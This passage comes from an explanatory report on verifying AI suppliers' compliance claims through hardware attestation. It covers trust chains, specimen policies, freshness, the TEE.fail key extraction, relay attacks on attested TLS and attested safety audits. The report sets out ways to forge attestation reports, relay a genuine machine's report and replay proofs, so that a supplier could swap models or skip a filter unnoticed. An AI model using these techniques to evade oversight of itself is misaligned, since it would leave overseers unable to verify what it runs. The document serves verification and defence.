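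The evidence can reach the verifier in two ways. In the "passport" model, the supplier's machine sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a signed result and shows it to the hospital, the regulator and other customers. In the "background-check" model, the hospital receives the evidence and forwards it to a verifier. The passport model saves work when a supplier has many customers, but it may let the supplier choose the verifier and when verification happens. The hospital then has to check who signed the result and when it expires.

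### From the key in the chip to the manufacturer

Before comparing any hashes, the verifier needs to know that a real chip signed the report. On an Intel machine the chain works as follows:

1. The quoting enclave signs the quote with an attestation key.
2. A second Intel program, the provisioning certification enclave, vouches for the attestation key by signing it with the machine's provisioning certification key (PCK).
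3. Intel issues a certificate for that machine's PCK.
4. The certificate leads back to Intel's root key, which the verifier has stored as a trust anchor.

Everything Intel's TDX attests depends on the second step. In *TEE.fail*, a study of attacks on this chain, Chuang, Seto and colleagues call the provisioning certification enclave the single source of trust for both TDX and SGX, Intel's older design. Anyone who holds a PCK can certify their own attestation key and use it to sign any report they like.

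AMD and Nvidia have their own root keys, so the verifier needs a trust anchor for each manufacturer whose parts are in the machine. It may also have to find certificates that the machine doesn't send. The Open Compute Project, an industry body that publishes open hardware specifications, doesn't require devices to send the intermediate certificates between their own certificate and the root, because devices often have little storage.

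The chain also depends on what happened in the factory. If the manufacturer generates a key outside the chip and copies it in, the key exists unencrypted somewhere along the way. Birkholz and colleagues note that its protection there can be as simple as locked doors and limited access. If the chip generates its own key pair, the private key never leaves the chip, but an attacker could replace the public key on its way to certification, and the manufacturer would then certify the attacker's key.

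A valid chain shows that the signature was made with a key that Intel certified for one particular machine. It doesn't show who owns that machine, where it is or whether anyone else has a copy of the key.

### A specimen policy

A strict policy for the supplier's machine might contain these rules:

1. The processor comes from Intel or AMD and every GPU from Nvidia, and each certificate chain ends at that manufacturer's root key.
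2. The processor's firmware has security version 8 or higher.
3. Debug mode is off.
4. The software measurements match release 12 or 13 of the supplier's system.
5. No certificate in the chains is on its issuer's revocation list, and the verifier fetched the lists in the past 24 hours.
6. The result expires after one hour.

The first rule specifies the trust anchors. A verifier that applies only this rule accepts every chip that Intel, AMD or Nvidia has certified, including chips that belong to strangers. Birkholz and colleagues compare this problem to that of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer.

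The second rule uses a minimum so that the machine still passes after an update, but the minimum has to rise when somebody finds a flaw. Thaler and colleagues describe a manufacturer that endorses firmware with measurement H as trusted, then learns of a vulnerability and endorses the same H as untrusted. Both statements are validly signed by a manufacturer in good standing. The verifier can tell which one applies only if the statements include validity periods, so the format needs a place for them.

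The third rule is necessary because a machine whose host can read the prompts may have the same launch measurement as one whose host can't. The fourth allows two releases so that the supplier can move its servers from one to the next without interruption.

The fifth rule relies on revocation lists. Intel publishes these for its PCK certificates through the same service that issues the certificates, according to Intel's *DCAP ECDSA Orientation*. A manufacturer can revoke a certificate only if it learns of a problem, so the rule protects the hospital only against key thefts that the manufacturer knows about.

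The last rule limits how long the hospital relies on one check. The machine's state or the policy can change right after the verifier signs the result. A shorter expiry time reduces this risk but can't remove it, and it requires more frequent checks.

Now suppose the supplier's machine sends genuine evidence that its firmware is at version 7 and its software is release 14, which came out last week. A second hospital has a laxer policy:

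| Rule | What the verifier finds | Strict policy | Lax policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Intel processor, Nvidia GPUs | Intel or AMD, with Nvidia: pass | Same rule: pass |
| Firmware version | 7 | At least 8: **fail** | At least 5: pass |
| Debug mode | Off | Off: pass | No rule |
| Software | Release 14 | Release 12 or 13: **fail** | Any release the supplier has signed: pass |
| Revocation | Not on a list fetched 3 hours ago | List up to 24 hours old: pass | List up to 30 days old: pass |
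| Expiry | – | 1 hour | 30 days |
| Verdict | | **Reject** | **Accept** |

Neither verifier has made a mistake, and both could truthfully tell a regulator that they had checked the supplier's attestation. A claim that a system "passed attestation" therefore means little unless it specifies the policy the verifier applied.

The delays allowed by the expiry and revocation rules add up. If Intel revokes the machine's certificate just after the verifier fetches the revocation list, the lax policy lets the verifier use the old list for 30 days and then issue a result that lasts another 30. The second hospital might therefore accept the machine for almost 60 days after the revocation. Under the strict policy, the longest delay is 25 hours.

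The strict policy also has drawbacks. The first hospital loses its service until the supplier updates the firmware and somebody reviews release 14. If the verifier returns only "no", the hospital can't distinguish this machine, which probably has no serious problem, from one running unknown software. If the result listed the failed rules, the hospital could allow, say, a week for the firmware update while refusing the unreviewed release.

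Birkholz and colleagues also allow a policy to check one item in the evidence against another, as the verifier does when it compares the nonces in the processor's and the GPU's reports.

### Where the reference values come from

Chip manufacturers publish the expected values for their own firmware, and several are adopting a common file format called CoRIM (Concise Reference Integrity Manifest). *A CoRIM Profile for Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture (CCA) Endorsements* (Fossati, 2026) applies the format to processors based on Arm's designs and covers the reference values and keys that a verifier needs. An IETF draft for Intel's products has fields for measurements, the identifier of the individual platform, the date of the platform's security level, and security advisories. A policy can therefore refer to a known flaw directly instead of relying on a version number.

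For rule 4, however, the supplier is the natural source. Even if an outside reviewer has read the source code of release 12, the hospital still needs to know that the file that matches the supplier's hash was built from that code.

A **reproducible build** provides this link because it turns the same source code into exactly the same file every time, whoever runs it. The reviewer compiles release 12 independently, hashes the result and sends the hash to the verifier, so nobody has to rely on the supplier's claim. This doesn't work for the model's weights, which nobody can recompile from source, so the verifier has to use the supplier's commitment as the reference value for them.

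Large cloud companies don't yet let customers check all the firmware they depend on against published source code. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 assessment by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, Google publishes the start-up firmware for its confidential virtual machines and signs the measurements. A customer can confirm that a machine runs the file Google intended, but Google hasn't published the source code and the build isn't reproducible, so finding out what the file does requires reverse engineering. According to the same assessment, Microsoft has published the source of the equivalent layer in its Azure cloud, but outsiders can't confirm that the running version was built from it.

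A verifier can also lack a reference value. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables that describe the hardware, and these tables can contain code that the operating system executes. Researchers showed that a malicious host can use them to access the virtual machine's protected memory. Intel's firmware can measure the tables, but the assessment reports that Google publishes no signed values for them. Without such values, the verifier cannot tell ordinary tables from malicious ones.

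Public logs address the risk that a supplier could give different reference values to different people. The supplier would enter the hash of every release in a log that anyone can read and nobody can edit afterwards, and the hospital's policy would accept only hashes in the log. The supplier could still log a bad release, but it couldn't make one just for this hospital without leaving a permanent record that a reviewer could find. The log would also let a regulator establish a year later which releases the hospital's verifier could have accepted.

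Publishing everything carries a security risk. Birkholz and colleagues warn that reference values and policies may show attackers which defences a system has and which old firmware it accepts. That risk seems reasonable for the hash of a release, but less so for a list of machines that still lack a security update.

### Who should do the appraisal

The simplest choice of appraiser is the cloud company that runs the machines. It knows its own hardware and can also state that the machine is in one of its data centres. Microsoft runs such a service for Azure. The Ritual employee calls it a "proprietary black box" because customers have to trust Microsoft's signature and can't check the hardware's claim themselves. If the supplier runs its own machines, appraisal by the operator means that the supplier checks its own evidence.

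Having the chip manufacturer appraise the evidence, as Intel's service does for TDX quotes, removes that conflict. The manufacturer also hears about flaws first. But it has a commercial interest in how serious those flaws appear, and if it considers an attack outside its responsibility, its service will continue to rate vulnerable machines as up to date.

An independent body has neither interest, at least in principle. Help Net Security's *DigiCert brings independent trust validation to confidential computing environments* reports that in June 2026 DigiCert, best known for issuing website certificates, agreed to act as a "neutral third-party root of trust" for Google Cloud. DigiCert will sign statements that systems in Google's cloud are authentic and unmodified. The two companies developed the service over a year and present it as a complement to Google's own attestation.

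The announcement leaves open whose reference values DigiCert uses, who writes the policy and whether anyone from DigiCert inspects the data centres. If DigiCert receives both the evidence and the expected values from Google, its signature would mainly add an outside record of what Google reported. That record would make it harder for Google to change its account later, but it wouldn't give the hospital an independent check of the firmware.

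A regulator could run its own verifier. Checking a report takes milliseconds, so the main expense would be staff to follow several manufacturers' firmware releases, review the supplier's software and change the policy on the day somebody discovers a flaw. The supplier might object to sending a regulator detailed evidence about its machines, but the architecture allows the supplier to ask for an attestation report from the verifier first.

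The regulator probably doesn't need to do all this itself. The architecture separates the verifier's owner, who sets the policy, from the verifier that applies it. A regulator could publish a minimum policy, with version numbers and expiry times, and let the hospital pay an independent body to apply it. The hospital could add stricter rules but not drop any of the regulator's. This would prevent the case in the table where two hospitals reach opposite verdicts and both say they have checked.

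### Forged reports with a genuine key

All these arrangements assume that only the chip can sign with its key. In October 2025, Chuang and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail, using a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and observes the traffic. They built it for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts and basic soldering tools, while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

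They used it to extract the PCK from an Intel machine that Intel's system rated UpToDate, its highest status. With that key they could sign any TDX or SGX report without running anything inside a TEE. According to the Ritual employee's assessment, one of the forged quotes contained nonsensical measurements and still passed Intel's standard verification at the highest level.

The result for AMD was narrower. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying they obtained attestation keys only "in some cases". On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted a signing key that ordinary software was using inside a confidential virtual machine. This breaks the virtual machine's confidentiality but doesn't by itself let anyone forge AMD's attestation reports.

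A forgery made with a stolen Intel key would pass the strict hospital's policy as well as the lax one's. The certificate chain ends at Intel's root, and the key came from a machine with current firmware. Intel doesn't know about the theft, so it hasn't revoked the certificate. The forger can write that debug mode is off, copy the measurements of release 12 from the public log, and produce a new report every hour.

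The attack also defeated the link between the processor and the GPU, although Chuang and colleagues did not extract a key from the GPU. Using Phala's software for running applications in TDX virtual machines, they presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. This was possible because the verifier relies on the processor's report to show which GPU belongs to the machine, and a forger can write any GPU's details into that report. The researchers then ran two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, without TEE protection while passing Nvidia's attestation.

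A supplier with a stolen key could therefore serve the hospital a cheaper model, skip filter G and read every prompt, while the reports still showed the reviewed release and the right weights.

Better protection for the signing key alone would not solve the problem. In another attack, which did not require Intel's attestation keys, Chuang and colleagues took a private key directly from the software of the blockchain project Secret Network and used it to obtain the master key that protects all the network's data.

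TEE.fail followed two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* explains that the earlier attacks worked only on DDR4, the previous generation of memory, while TEE.fail works on DDR5 and so affects the latest confidential virtual machines. A supplier can't avoid the problem by buying the newer servers now on sale.

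### Why "out of scope" matters here

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation for this attack because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. SecurityWeek reports that Intel took the same position, and that both companies had responded the same way to the two earlier attacks.

The position is reasonable for the customers these products were designed for. A bank that rents servers from a cloud company wants protection from flaws in the cloud's software and from administrators who log in remotely, but it relies on the company to guard its buildings. According to the Ritual employee, a Google data centre has armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control, and anyone attaching a device to a running server there would need help from several people and would probably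 leave traces.

In a compliance check, however, the supplier often owns the servers, so the party whose claim needs checking also controls the building. It can take a server out of service, work on it for a week and put it back. The manufacturers assume that the operator protects the hardware, which here means assuming that the supplier won't cheat, and that is what the hospital wanted evidence about. Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in blockchain networks, which use TEEs so that nobody has to trust the operators, although the chips' designers assumed that people would.

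Renting from a cloud company helps if that company has no stake in the supplier's claims. The hospital should check this, because several large AI developers run their own clouds or have cloud companies as major investors. For example, if a hospital buys a Google model that runs in Google's cloud, the same company supplies the model, operates the machines and guards them.

Another possible defence is to have several operators run the same work. The Ritual employee points out that adding operators strengthens integrity but weakens confidentiality. If three operators run the same prompt, one honest operator is enough to expose a false answer from the others, but each operator receives the patient's data and could leak it. The hospital could use this approach with invented prompts to check the identity clause, as long as all three machines run an exactly repeatable version of the model.

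### Checking who holds the chip

Responses to TEE.fail have mostly concerned who has custody of the machine. Chuang and colleagues describe two methods. With location verification, the verifier requires evidence that the chip is in a secure cloud data centre. With a list of approved chips, it accepts only individual processors known to be in a safe place. Birkholz and colleagues anticipated the second method in 2023, noting that a verifier can store the keys of particular devices instead of the manufacturer's root key. One reason they gave was that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible.

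In the specimen policy, this would be a seventh rule, requiring the processor's identifier to be on the hospital's list. A forger who buys a server, extracts its key and signs reports at home would fail this rule because that server isn't on the list, but one who extracts a key from a listed server would still pass. With this rule, the hospital would have to worry about key extraction only in the buildings that house the listed processors, rather than from any Intel chip in the world.

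Cloud companies differ in the evidence they can offer for such a rule. In the first half of 2026, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Microsoft's and Amazon's attestation included a signature that tied the machine to their clouds. Google's standard confidential virtual machines had nothing comparable, so anyone could run Google's published firmware on their own Intel server and produce a report that looked as if it came from a Google data centre. Google was reportedly working on a fix. The arrangement with DigiCert may be related, but the announcement is too vague to tell.

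Intel has proposed a general solution. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, define a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. It works in four steps:

1. The evidence from an Intel machine includes a platform instance identity (PIID).
2. The owner, or someone acting for it, signs a statement that the machine with this PIID belongs to the owner between two dates.
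3. The verifier compares the PIID in the statement with the one in the evidence. If they match, it adds the owner's name to its result.
4. The hospital decides whether that owner is acceptable.

Any hosting company could issue such statements, not just the three largest clouds. Intel has released open-source tools for creating and checking them, but the Ritual employee knew of no equivalent for AMD.

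Bronk and colleagues require the hospital to decide separately which signers to trust, and they warn that the signer may not be the machine's owner. The statement identifies the owner but doesn't give the machine's location or the quality of the locks. If the supplier owns the server and signs the statement, the hospital learns nothing new.

The handling of stolen keys may be weaker than it appears. The draft recommends factory-resetting a machine when it changes owners, which gives it a new PIID. The Ritual employee expects a reset to help after a key theft too, because a forged report with the old PIID won't match the owner's current statement. That seems to depend on the verifier looking up the current statement. A forger who still has the old key could send the old statement with the forged report, and the format provides no way to revoke a single statement before it expires. Intel's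 tool gives statements a five-year lifetime by default, although Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter ones. The hospital would have to rely on Intel revoking the machine's certificate or on the signer revoking the certificate behind a whole batch of statements.

An alliance called Proof of Cloud has people check that particular hardware is under a particular provider's control, rather than relying on the owner's word. The alliance is meant to record the results in a public registry. When the Ritual employee reviewed it, only this first level of checking was in operation, outsiders could not search the registry, and the need to check each processor by hand made it hard to expand. The alliance had planned continuous monitoring but not deployed it, so an operator could presumably move a server after the visit. Even so, a visit by an outsider is the only one of these methods that gives the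 hospital evidence about a server in the supplier's own building.

A hardware fix looks distant. Chuang and colleagues traced the weakness to memory encryption that always encrypts the same data the same way. Intel's earlier design for personal computers was stronger but could protect only 512 megabytes, while the server version had to protect a terabyte. Intel has indicated that it can't change the encryption in existing processors with an update, and combining the stronger encryption with large memories still needs research. Other groups are working on chips that regenerate their signing key from tiny physical variations in the silicon, so that probing tends to destroy the key, but the Ritual employee describes these as multi-year programmes.

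In the meantime, the value of an accepted report depends heavily on who could have had physical access to the machine. If the supplier rents servers from an unrelated cloud company that vouches for the individual chips, forging a report would require help from someone inside a guarded building, and the hospital can probably accept the remaining risk for ordinary use. If the servers are in the supplier's own building, the hospital should treat the report as good evidence against outside tampering and honest mistakes, but weak evidence against tampering by the supplier.

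## Freshness and binding evidence to a live connection

A genuine report that passes a strict policy can still mislead the hospital. The supplier may be reusing a report saved on an earlier day, the machine may have changed since it signed the report, or the report may come from a different machine from the one receiving the hospital's prompts over the connection. The hospital has to check for each of these problems.

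### Nonces, timestamps and epochs

The RATS architecture by Birkholz and colleagues lists three ways to show that a report is recent: nonces, synchronised clocks and epoch identifiers.

Suppose the verifier sends a nonce at 09:00:00 and receives a report containing it two seconds later. The machine must have signed the report within those two seconds. The verifier needs only its own clock, but it must choose nonces that the supplier can't predict. If the supplier could guess next week's nonces, it could collect signed reports for them today. Only the party that chose the nonce, or someone who trusts that party, can rely on it as evidence of freshness. IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation* (2026), a draft about requesting certificates, therefore leaves open who creates the nonce. The relying party can create it and pass it to the verifier, or can check for it in the verifier's result.

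Attestation reports in Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages with AI originally lacked a nonce. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), an attacker who compromised a single session could have reused its report indefinitely to make users' devices trust a fake server running anywhere. Meta responded by adding to every report the random number that the user's device sends when it opens a connection.

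With timestamps, the machine writes the time into its report. This needs no exchange of messages, and a regulator can still read the date months later. But the machine's clock has to agree with the verifier's, and the supplier must not be able to change it. A virtual machine often takes its time from the host, so a supplier that controls the host could set the clock forward a week, collect reports and present them when their dates arrive.

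Epoch identifiers avoid the need for clocks. *Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) describes a service, the Epoch Bell, that sends every party a new marker at intervals. The machine includes the latest marker in its report, and the verifier accepts only the current one. Everyone has to trust the Epoch Bell, and the method is only as precise as the interval. If the service sends a marker every five minutes, a report from 09:00 looks as recent as one from 09:04. Anyone who can delay the hospital's markers can also make an old report look current.

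Reusing stored results can defeat all three methods. Microsoft's *RFC 9334 RATS architecture alignment*, a design note for software that lets AI agents check one another, describes an option for requiring fresh evidence. When it is on, the software ignores its cache of earlier results and sends a new nonce on every call. A hospital using such software should check that this option is on.

### When the machine changes after the report

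Suppose the supplier's machine produces a good report at 09:00. Just after 09:05, an administrator switches filter G to a more permissive set of rules, and at 09:10 the machine answers a clinician. Suppose also that the inference server hashes each rules file before using it and adds the hash to a run-time register. What the verifier may conclude at 09:10 depends on how often it asks for a report:

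| Schedule | Latest evidence at 09:10 | What the verifier may conclude | What it can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up only | The 09:00 report, which is good | The machine had the reviewed rules at 09:00 | Which rules filtered the 09:10 answer |
| Every minute | Reports from 09:06 onwards, which show the new rules | The machine no longer meets the policy, so the hospital should refuse the answer | Which answers between 09:05 and 09:06 used the new rules |
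| One for each answer | A report covering the nonce, the prompt, the answer and the rules in use | This answer came through the new rules, so the hospital should refuse it | Whether the measured software has a flaw that lets it record the wrong rules |

If attestation happens only at start-up, the hospital accepts the answer and has no reason to suspect anything. With a report every minute, a hospital that sends two prompts a second could accept up to 120 answers before the verifier notices. It could hold each answer until the next report arrives, but clinicians would then wait up to a minute.

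The administrator might also switch the rules at 09:05:10 and switch them back at 09:05:50. The register keeps both changes in its history, so the 09:06 report reveals them. If the server instead reports only the rules in force when it makes each report, the 09:05 and 09:06 reports both look good.

All three schedules fail if the server doesn't record the change, because a new report repeats the original launch measurement. More frequent attestation helps only if measured code records the change or the change affects a setting the hardware reports.

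Nvidia describes the attestation handshake as "typically a one-time startup event" and says it adds no delay to individual requests. In Nvidia's design, the check is mainly used to decide whether to send the machine secrets, such as the keys that decrypt the model. One check at start-up suits that purpose because the model's owner decides only once. That check gives the hospital much weaker evidence about an answer produced hours or weeks later.

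As a compromise, a supplier could have the machine create a signing key inside the TEE at start-up, authenticate that key in the start-up report, and sign every answer with it. This ties each answer to the attested machine and takes little computation, but an answer signed at 09:10 still relies on the measurement taken at start-up at 09:00. A buyer who hears that "every answer is attested" should ask whether the supplier produces a new attestation report for each answer or only signs each answer with a key attested at start-up.

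Sometimes the host can change a setting that the hardware should keep fixed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, researchers at ETH Zurich turned on debug mode in an AMD confidential virtual machine after attestation, without the virtual machine detecting the change. Attesting again would not have reliably exposed it, because the same attack could forge reports. AMD has published firmware updates, so the verifier should raise the minimum firmware version it accepts.

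### A fresh report from the wrong machine

Suppose the hospital connects to machine B and sends it a nonce. Machine B has no TEE, so it forwards the nonce to machine A, which has one. Machine A signs a fresh and truthful report about itself, and B passes it back. The signature, the measurements and the nonce are all correct, so the hospital sends its patient data to B.

In *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (2008), Parno called this a cuckoo attack and showed that any straightforward way of establishing trust in the TPM in a particular machine was vulnerable to it. He suggested possible solutions but found none fully satisfying.

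For a compliance claim, the person in the middle could be the supplier, not just an outsider who has intercepted the connection. The supplier could keep one reviewed machine to answer every nonce, and serve the hospital from twenty others that run a cheaper model without the filter.

An obvious defence is to put a key in the report. The hospital's connection uses TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, and the server proves its identity in TLS by signing with a private key. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, explain how Cocos AI, a platform for running AI on several parties' confidential data, did this:

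1. The client sends a random 64-byte nonce as it opens the connection.
2. The machine creates a new key pair inside the TEE.
3. It hashes the public key together with the nonce and puts the result in the report's guest data field.
4. It sends the report inside its TLS certificate.
5. The client recomputes the hash from the certificate's public key and its own nonce, then checks the report.

Machine B can no longer just forward A's report, because it also has to sign with A's private key. But if B obtains that key, the report no longer protects the hospital.

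### Why the report has to cover the shared secret

A TLS connection begins with a handshake in which the two sides agree on a secret that nobody else can compute. Each side picks a private number, raises a public base to that power and sends the result. In this example, the base is 2 and the arithmetic is modulo 101, as in the earlier examples. The hospital picks 6 and sends 2^6 = 64. Machine A picks 9 and sends 7, because 2^9 = 512 ≡ 7 (mod 101). The hospital computes 7^6 and A computes 64^9, and both get 85.

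To read the hospital's data, B has to send its own number. Suppose it picks 4 and sends 2^4 = 16. The hospital then computes 16^6 = 5 and B computes 64^4 = 5. Even if B forwards the hospital's 64 to A, A's secret is still 85. If A's report covered a hash of the secret, the hospital would expect a hash of 5, find a hash of 85 and reject the report. B could avoid the mismatch by passing on A's 7, but then the secret would be 85, which B can't compute. A report that covered only the nonce and A's public key would not produce this mismatch.

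Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, tested whether existing designs close this gap. They used ProVerif, a program that models an attacker who controls the network and searches for ways to break a protocol without breaking its encryption. They examined four values that a machine might put in its report:

- the nonce that TLS already sends
- a separate nonce for attestation
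- the "early exporter", which both sides derive from the client's opening message
- the server's public key

With three combinations of these, they had seven designs, and ProVerif found a relay attack on every one.

They define three levels of binding. The first ties the evidence to the shared secret, the second to the key that encrypts the handshake, and the third to the key that encrypts the application's data, which here means prompts and answers. Each level implies the ones below it. Sardar (2026), in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, reports that none of the existing designs reached even the first. The group's own modification of the handshake reaches the second. They doubt that attestation inside the handshake can reach the third, because the application key depends on the handshake messages up to the server's last one, and the server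 has to send its report before that message.

Sardar's earlier work found a related problem, the diversion attack, in which a connection meant for one server ends at another that the attacker has compromised. Sardar's *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* says the attack affected both an earlier version of the draft internet standard for attested TLS and Intel's RA-TLS, which produces its evidence before the handshake starts. The evidence in these designs identifies the software well but not the particular server.

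### What the attacker needs

Descriptions of the relay attack disagree about how hard it is, partly because they cover two different attacks. If the attestation report contains only the TLS nonce, as in Meta's fix after the audit, the attacker described by Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet only has to forward the nonce to a genuine machine. If the report also contains the server's public key, the attacker needs the matching private key as well.

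MITRE's official vulnerability record for the second attack, *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026), covers CVE-2026-33697, which has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. The attacker must first extract the server's TLS private key through physical access, a side channel, or a flaw in how the processor runs instructions ahead of time. In March 2026 the record listed no known exploitation.

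Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, insist that the attack works without physical access. The two accounts are compatible, since an attacker could get a key in other ways. The operator might load it from outside the TEE, a bug might leak it, or a weak random-number generator might make it predictable. The paper mentions a fault in some AMD processors that could return poor random numbers while signalling success, but doesn't claim that the fault exposed any of these systems.

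Miladinovic and colleagues reply that their protocol is secure as long as the private key never leaves the TEE, and that an attacker would also have to intercept the connection. Both requirements make an attack harder for an outsider. But the hospital's supplier already receives the connection, and if it owns the server, it could try to extract the key with a device like Chuang and colleagues'. The supplier could also write the key-handling code so that it leaks the key, and hope that the reviewer misses it.

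Sardar and colleagues compare their severity score with those of other attacks on confidential computing and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links. The comparison doesn't support this conclusion very well. TEE.fail has no score, and the manufacturers' decision to put physical attacks of that kind outside their products' scope doesn't indicate how much damage the attack can do.

### Which services were affected

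| System | What the report contained | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Attestation nonce and public key | Confirmed by the vendor in February 2026; no patch when MITRE published its record in March |
| Contrast, from Edgeless Systems | Attestation nonce and public key | Vendor advisory in July; still vulnerable in September, according to Sardar and colleagues |
| Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp | TLS nonce; a later specification uses an attestation nonce and public key | Still vulnerable in September, according to Sardar and colleagues |
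| Privasys | Evidence not tied to the TLS session | Vendor advisories in September, followed by a move to attestation after the handshake |

Sardar and colleagues' September draft lists only Contrast and Meta's system as still vulnerable, which suggests Cocos AI has since fixed or dropped the old design. Cocos AI published two more advisories in August, both rated critical. One concerned a verifier that could accept an AMD report with an empty guest data field, so the binding could fail even where the design required it. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its example code in July, and the draft standard behind that code was withdrawn a day later.

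Privasys has still had problems since moving to a new design. In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108268* (2026) reported a critical flaw in one of the company's products, again in origin validation. The flaw affects versions before tdx-v0.2.43 and tdx-gpu-v0.6.27.

Meta's case also shows the limits of an ordinary security review. Trail of Bits considered the TLS nonce enough to tie each report to one connection. The nonce does stop an attacker from reusing an old report, but the audit, which used no formal methods, missed that an attacker can forward a new nonce. Sardar argues that the TLS nonce doesn't provide freshness either. He may be thinking of long connections, since a connection has only one such nonce and a second report on it would look no newer than the first.

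### Attesting after the handshake

The remedy that Sardar and colleagues recommend is to finish the handshake first:

1. The hospital and the machine complete an ordinary TLS handshake.
2. The hospital sends a nonce over the encrypted connection.
3. Each side derives the same value from the connection's secrets, using a standard TLS function called an exporter.
4. The machine puts a hash of the nonce and this value in its report.
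5. The hospital recomputes the hash, appraises the report and only then sends patient data.

Machine B fails at the last step even if it has stolen A's private key. B's connection to the hospital and its connection to A have different secrets, so A's report contains the wrong value. This check assumes that the measured code on A takes the value from its own connection, because the relay would work again if B could make A sign any value.

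The hospital can repeat steps 2 to 5 every minute, or for every answer, without reconnecting. Sardar and colleagues cite this as a reason not to put attestation inside the handshake, because a system that needs repeated checks must support attestation after the handshake anyway. But, as Miladinovic and colleagues point out, the connection can then carry data before attestation is complete, so the hospital's software has to hold the data back.

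As of April 2026, Sardar knew of no attacks on the remedy, but its formal analysis was still under way (*Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*, 2026). Sardar also helped write the proposal, so the hospital would want someone else to check it.

Some news coverage, such as SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, suggested a wider failure. Van Lare (2026) objects in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the researchers broke one way of binding attestation to a connection, not the hardware or remote attestation itself. He works for Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing software, but he is right about what the analysis covers. In a relay attack, machine A's report is true, but the hospital mistakes it for a report about B.

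In Van Lare's preferred design, unlike Sardar's, the machine attests before any session exists, receives a secret only if it passes, and uses that secret to set up the connection, so a machine that never passed attestation can't authenticate. However, this seems to move the problem to delivering the secret, which must reach only the attested machine. If the sender encrypts the secret with a key from the report and the supplier has extracted the matching private key, the supplier gets the secret too.

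### Replaying a zero-knowledge proof

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't go out of date the way a report does. If M(x) = y was true in March, it is still true in November, and the March proof will still verify. The risk is that the supplier presents that proof as evidence about something else.

Suppose a clinician asks a common question about a drug dose. The supplier replaced model M with a cheaper one in June, but it has kept M's answer to the same question and the proof that goes with it. If it sends both, the proof is valid. The hospital needs the following among the proof's public inputs:

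- the commitment c, to compare with the model it has agreed to use
- the prompt and the answer, to compare with its own records
- a request number or nonce that it chose for this request
- the date or period that the claim covers

The proof has to depend on these values. If the verifier's software displays a date that neither the circuit nor the Fiat–Shamir hash covers, the supplier can attach a new date to an old proof.

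A date that the supplier enters is also only the supplier's claim, because the proof itself doesn't establish when it was made. The hospital's nonce shows that the supplier made the proof after the hospital chose the nonce. The supplier can show that a proof existed by a certain day by publishing its hash in a public log that day. A regulator who checks test scores long afterwards would probably want both a nonce and a log entry, to rule out proofs made before its request or after the deadline.

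The hospital also needs a list of the commitments it currently accepts, with an end date for each, because the test score behind an old commitment remains true after the supplier withdraws the model.

Relaying is less of a problem for proofs than for attestation. If the proof shows that y is the committed model's answer to the hospital's own prompt, it doesn't matter which machine computed y or who forwarded the proof. But the proof doesn't show where the prompt went, so to protect patient confidentiality, the hospital still needs to know which machine is at the other end of the connection.

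## What attestation has been used to show about AI systems

A fresh report bound to the hospital's own connection identifies code, but the supplier's clauses are about a model, a score and a filter. To provide evidence for those clauses, developers extend the method for putting a hash of the weights into the report. The measured program also runs a computation, such as a safety test, and the report covers the computation's inputs and outputs.

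Four published systems use this method. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) runs safety tests on models that the tester never sees. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) and its successor for large models, *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), produce signed statements about training data, models and individual answers. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a filter ran by including it in the measured code.

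| System | Measured at the start | Loaded afterwards | What the signature covers | What a verifier may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits | The program that hashes the files and runs the test | Model, test code and test questions | Hashes of all three, and the score | This model got this score on this test |
| Laminator | A script that computes one property | Model, dataset or both | Hashes of the inputs, and the result | The property had this value |
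| PAL\*M | A virtual machine with scripts for many operations | Model, datasets and request | The operation, a challenge, and hashes of inputs and outputs | This operation turned these inputs into these outputs |
| Proof-of-Guardrail | The filter and a wrapper program around it | The developer's private agent | A hash of the prompt and answer | The answer passed through the wrapper and its filter |

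### Testing a model without showing the supplier the questions

Attestable Audits works as follows:

1. A TEE starts from a public image and creates a key pair. Its first report contains the image's measurement and the public key.
2. The supplier checks this report and encrypts the model with the key. The auditor does the same with the test code and questions.
3. The TEE decrypts everything and runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither party's files can interfere with the measurements. It outputs a single score, R.
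4. It signs R together with the hashes of the model, test code and questions, and publishes the report in a public log.
5. Later, a TEE that serves users loads the model and stops if its hash differs from the one in the log. It signs each prompt and answer together with the model's hash and R.

The last report supports the identity and test clauses together, because it links an answer to a model and that model to a score.

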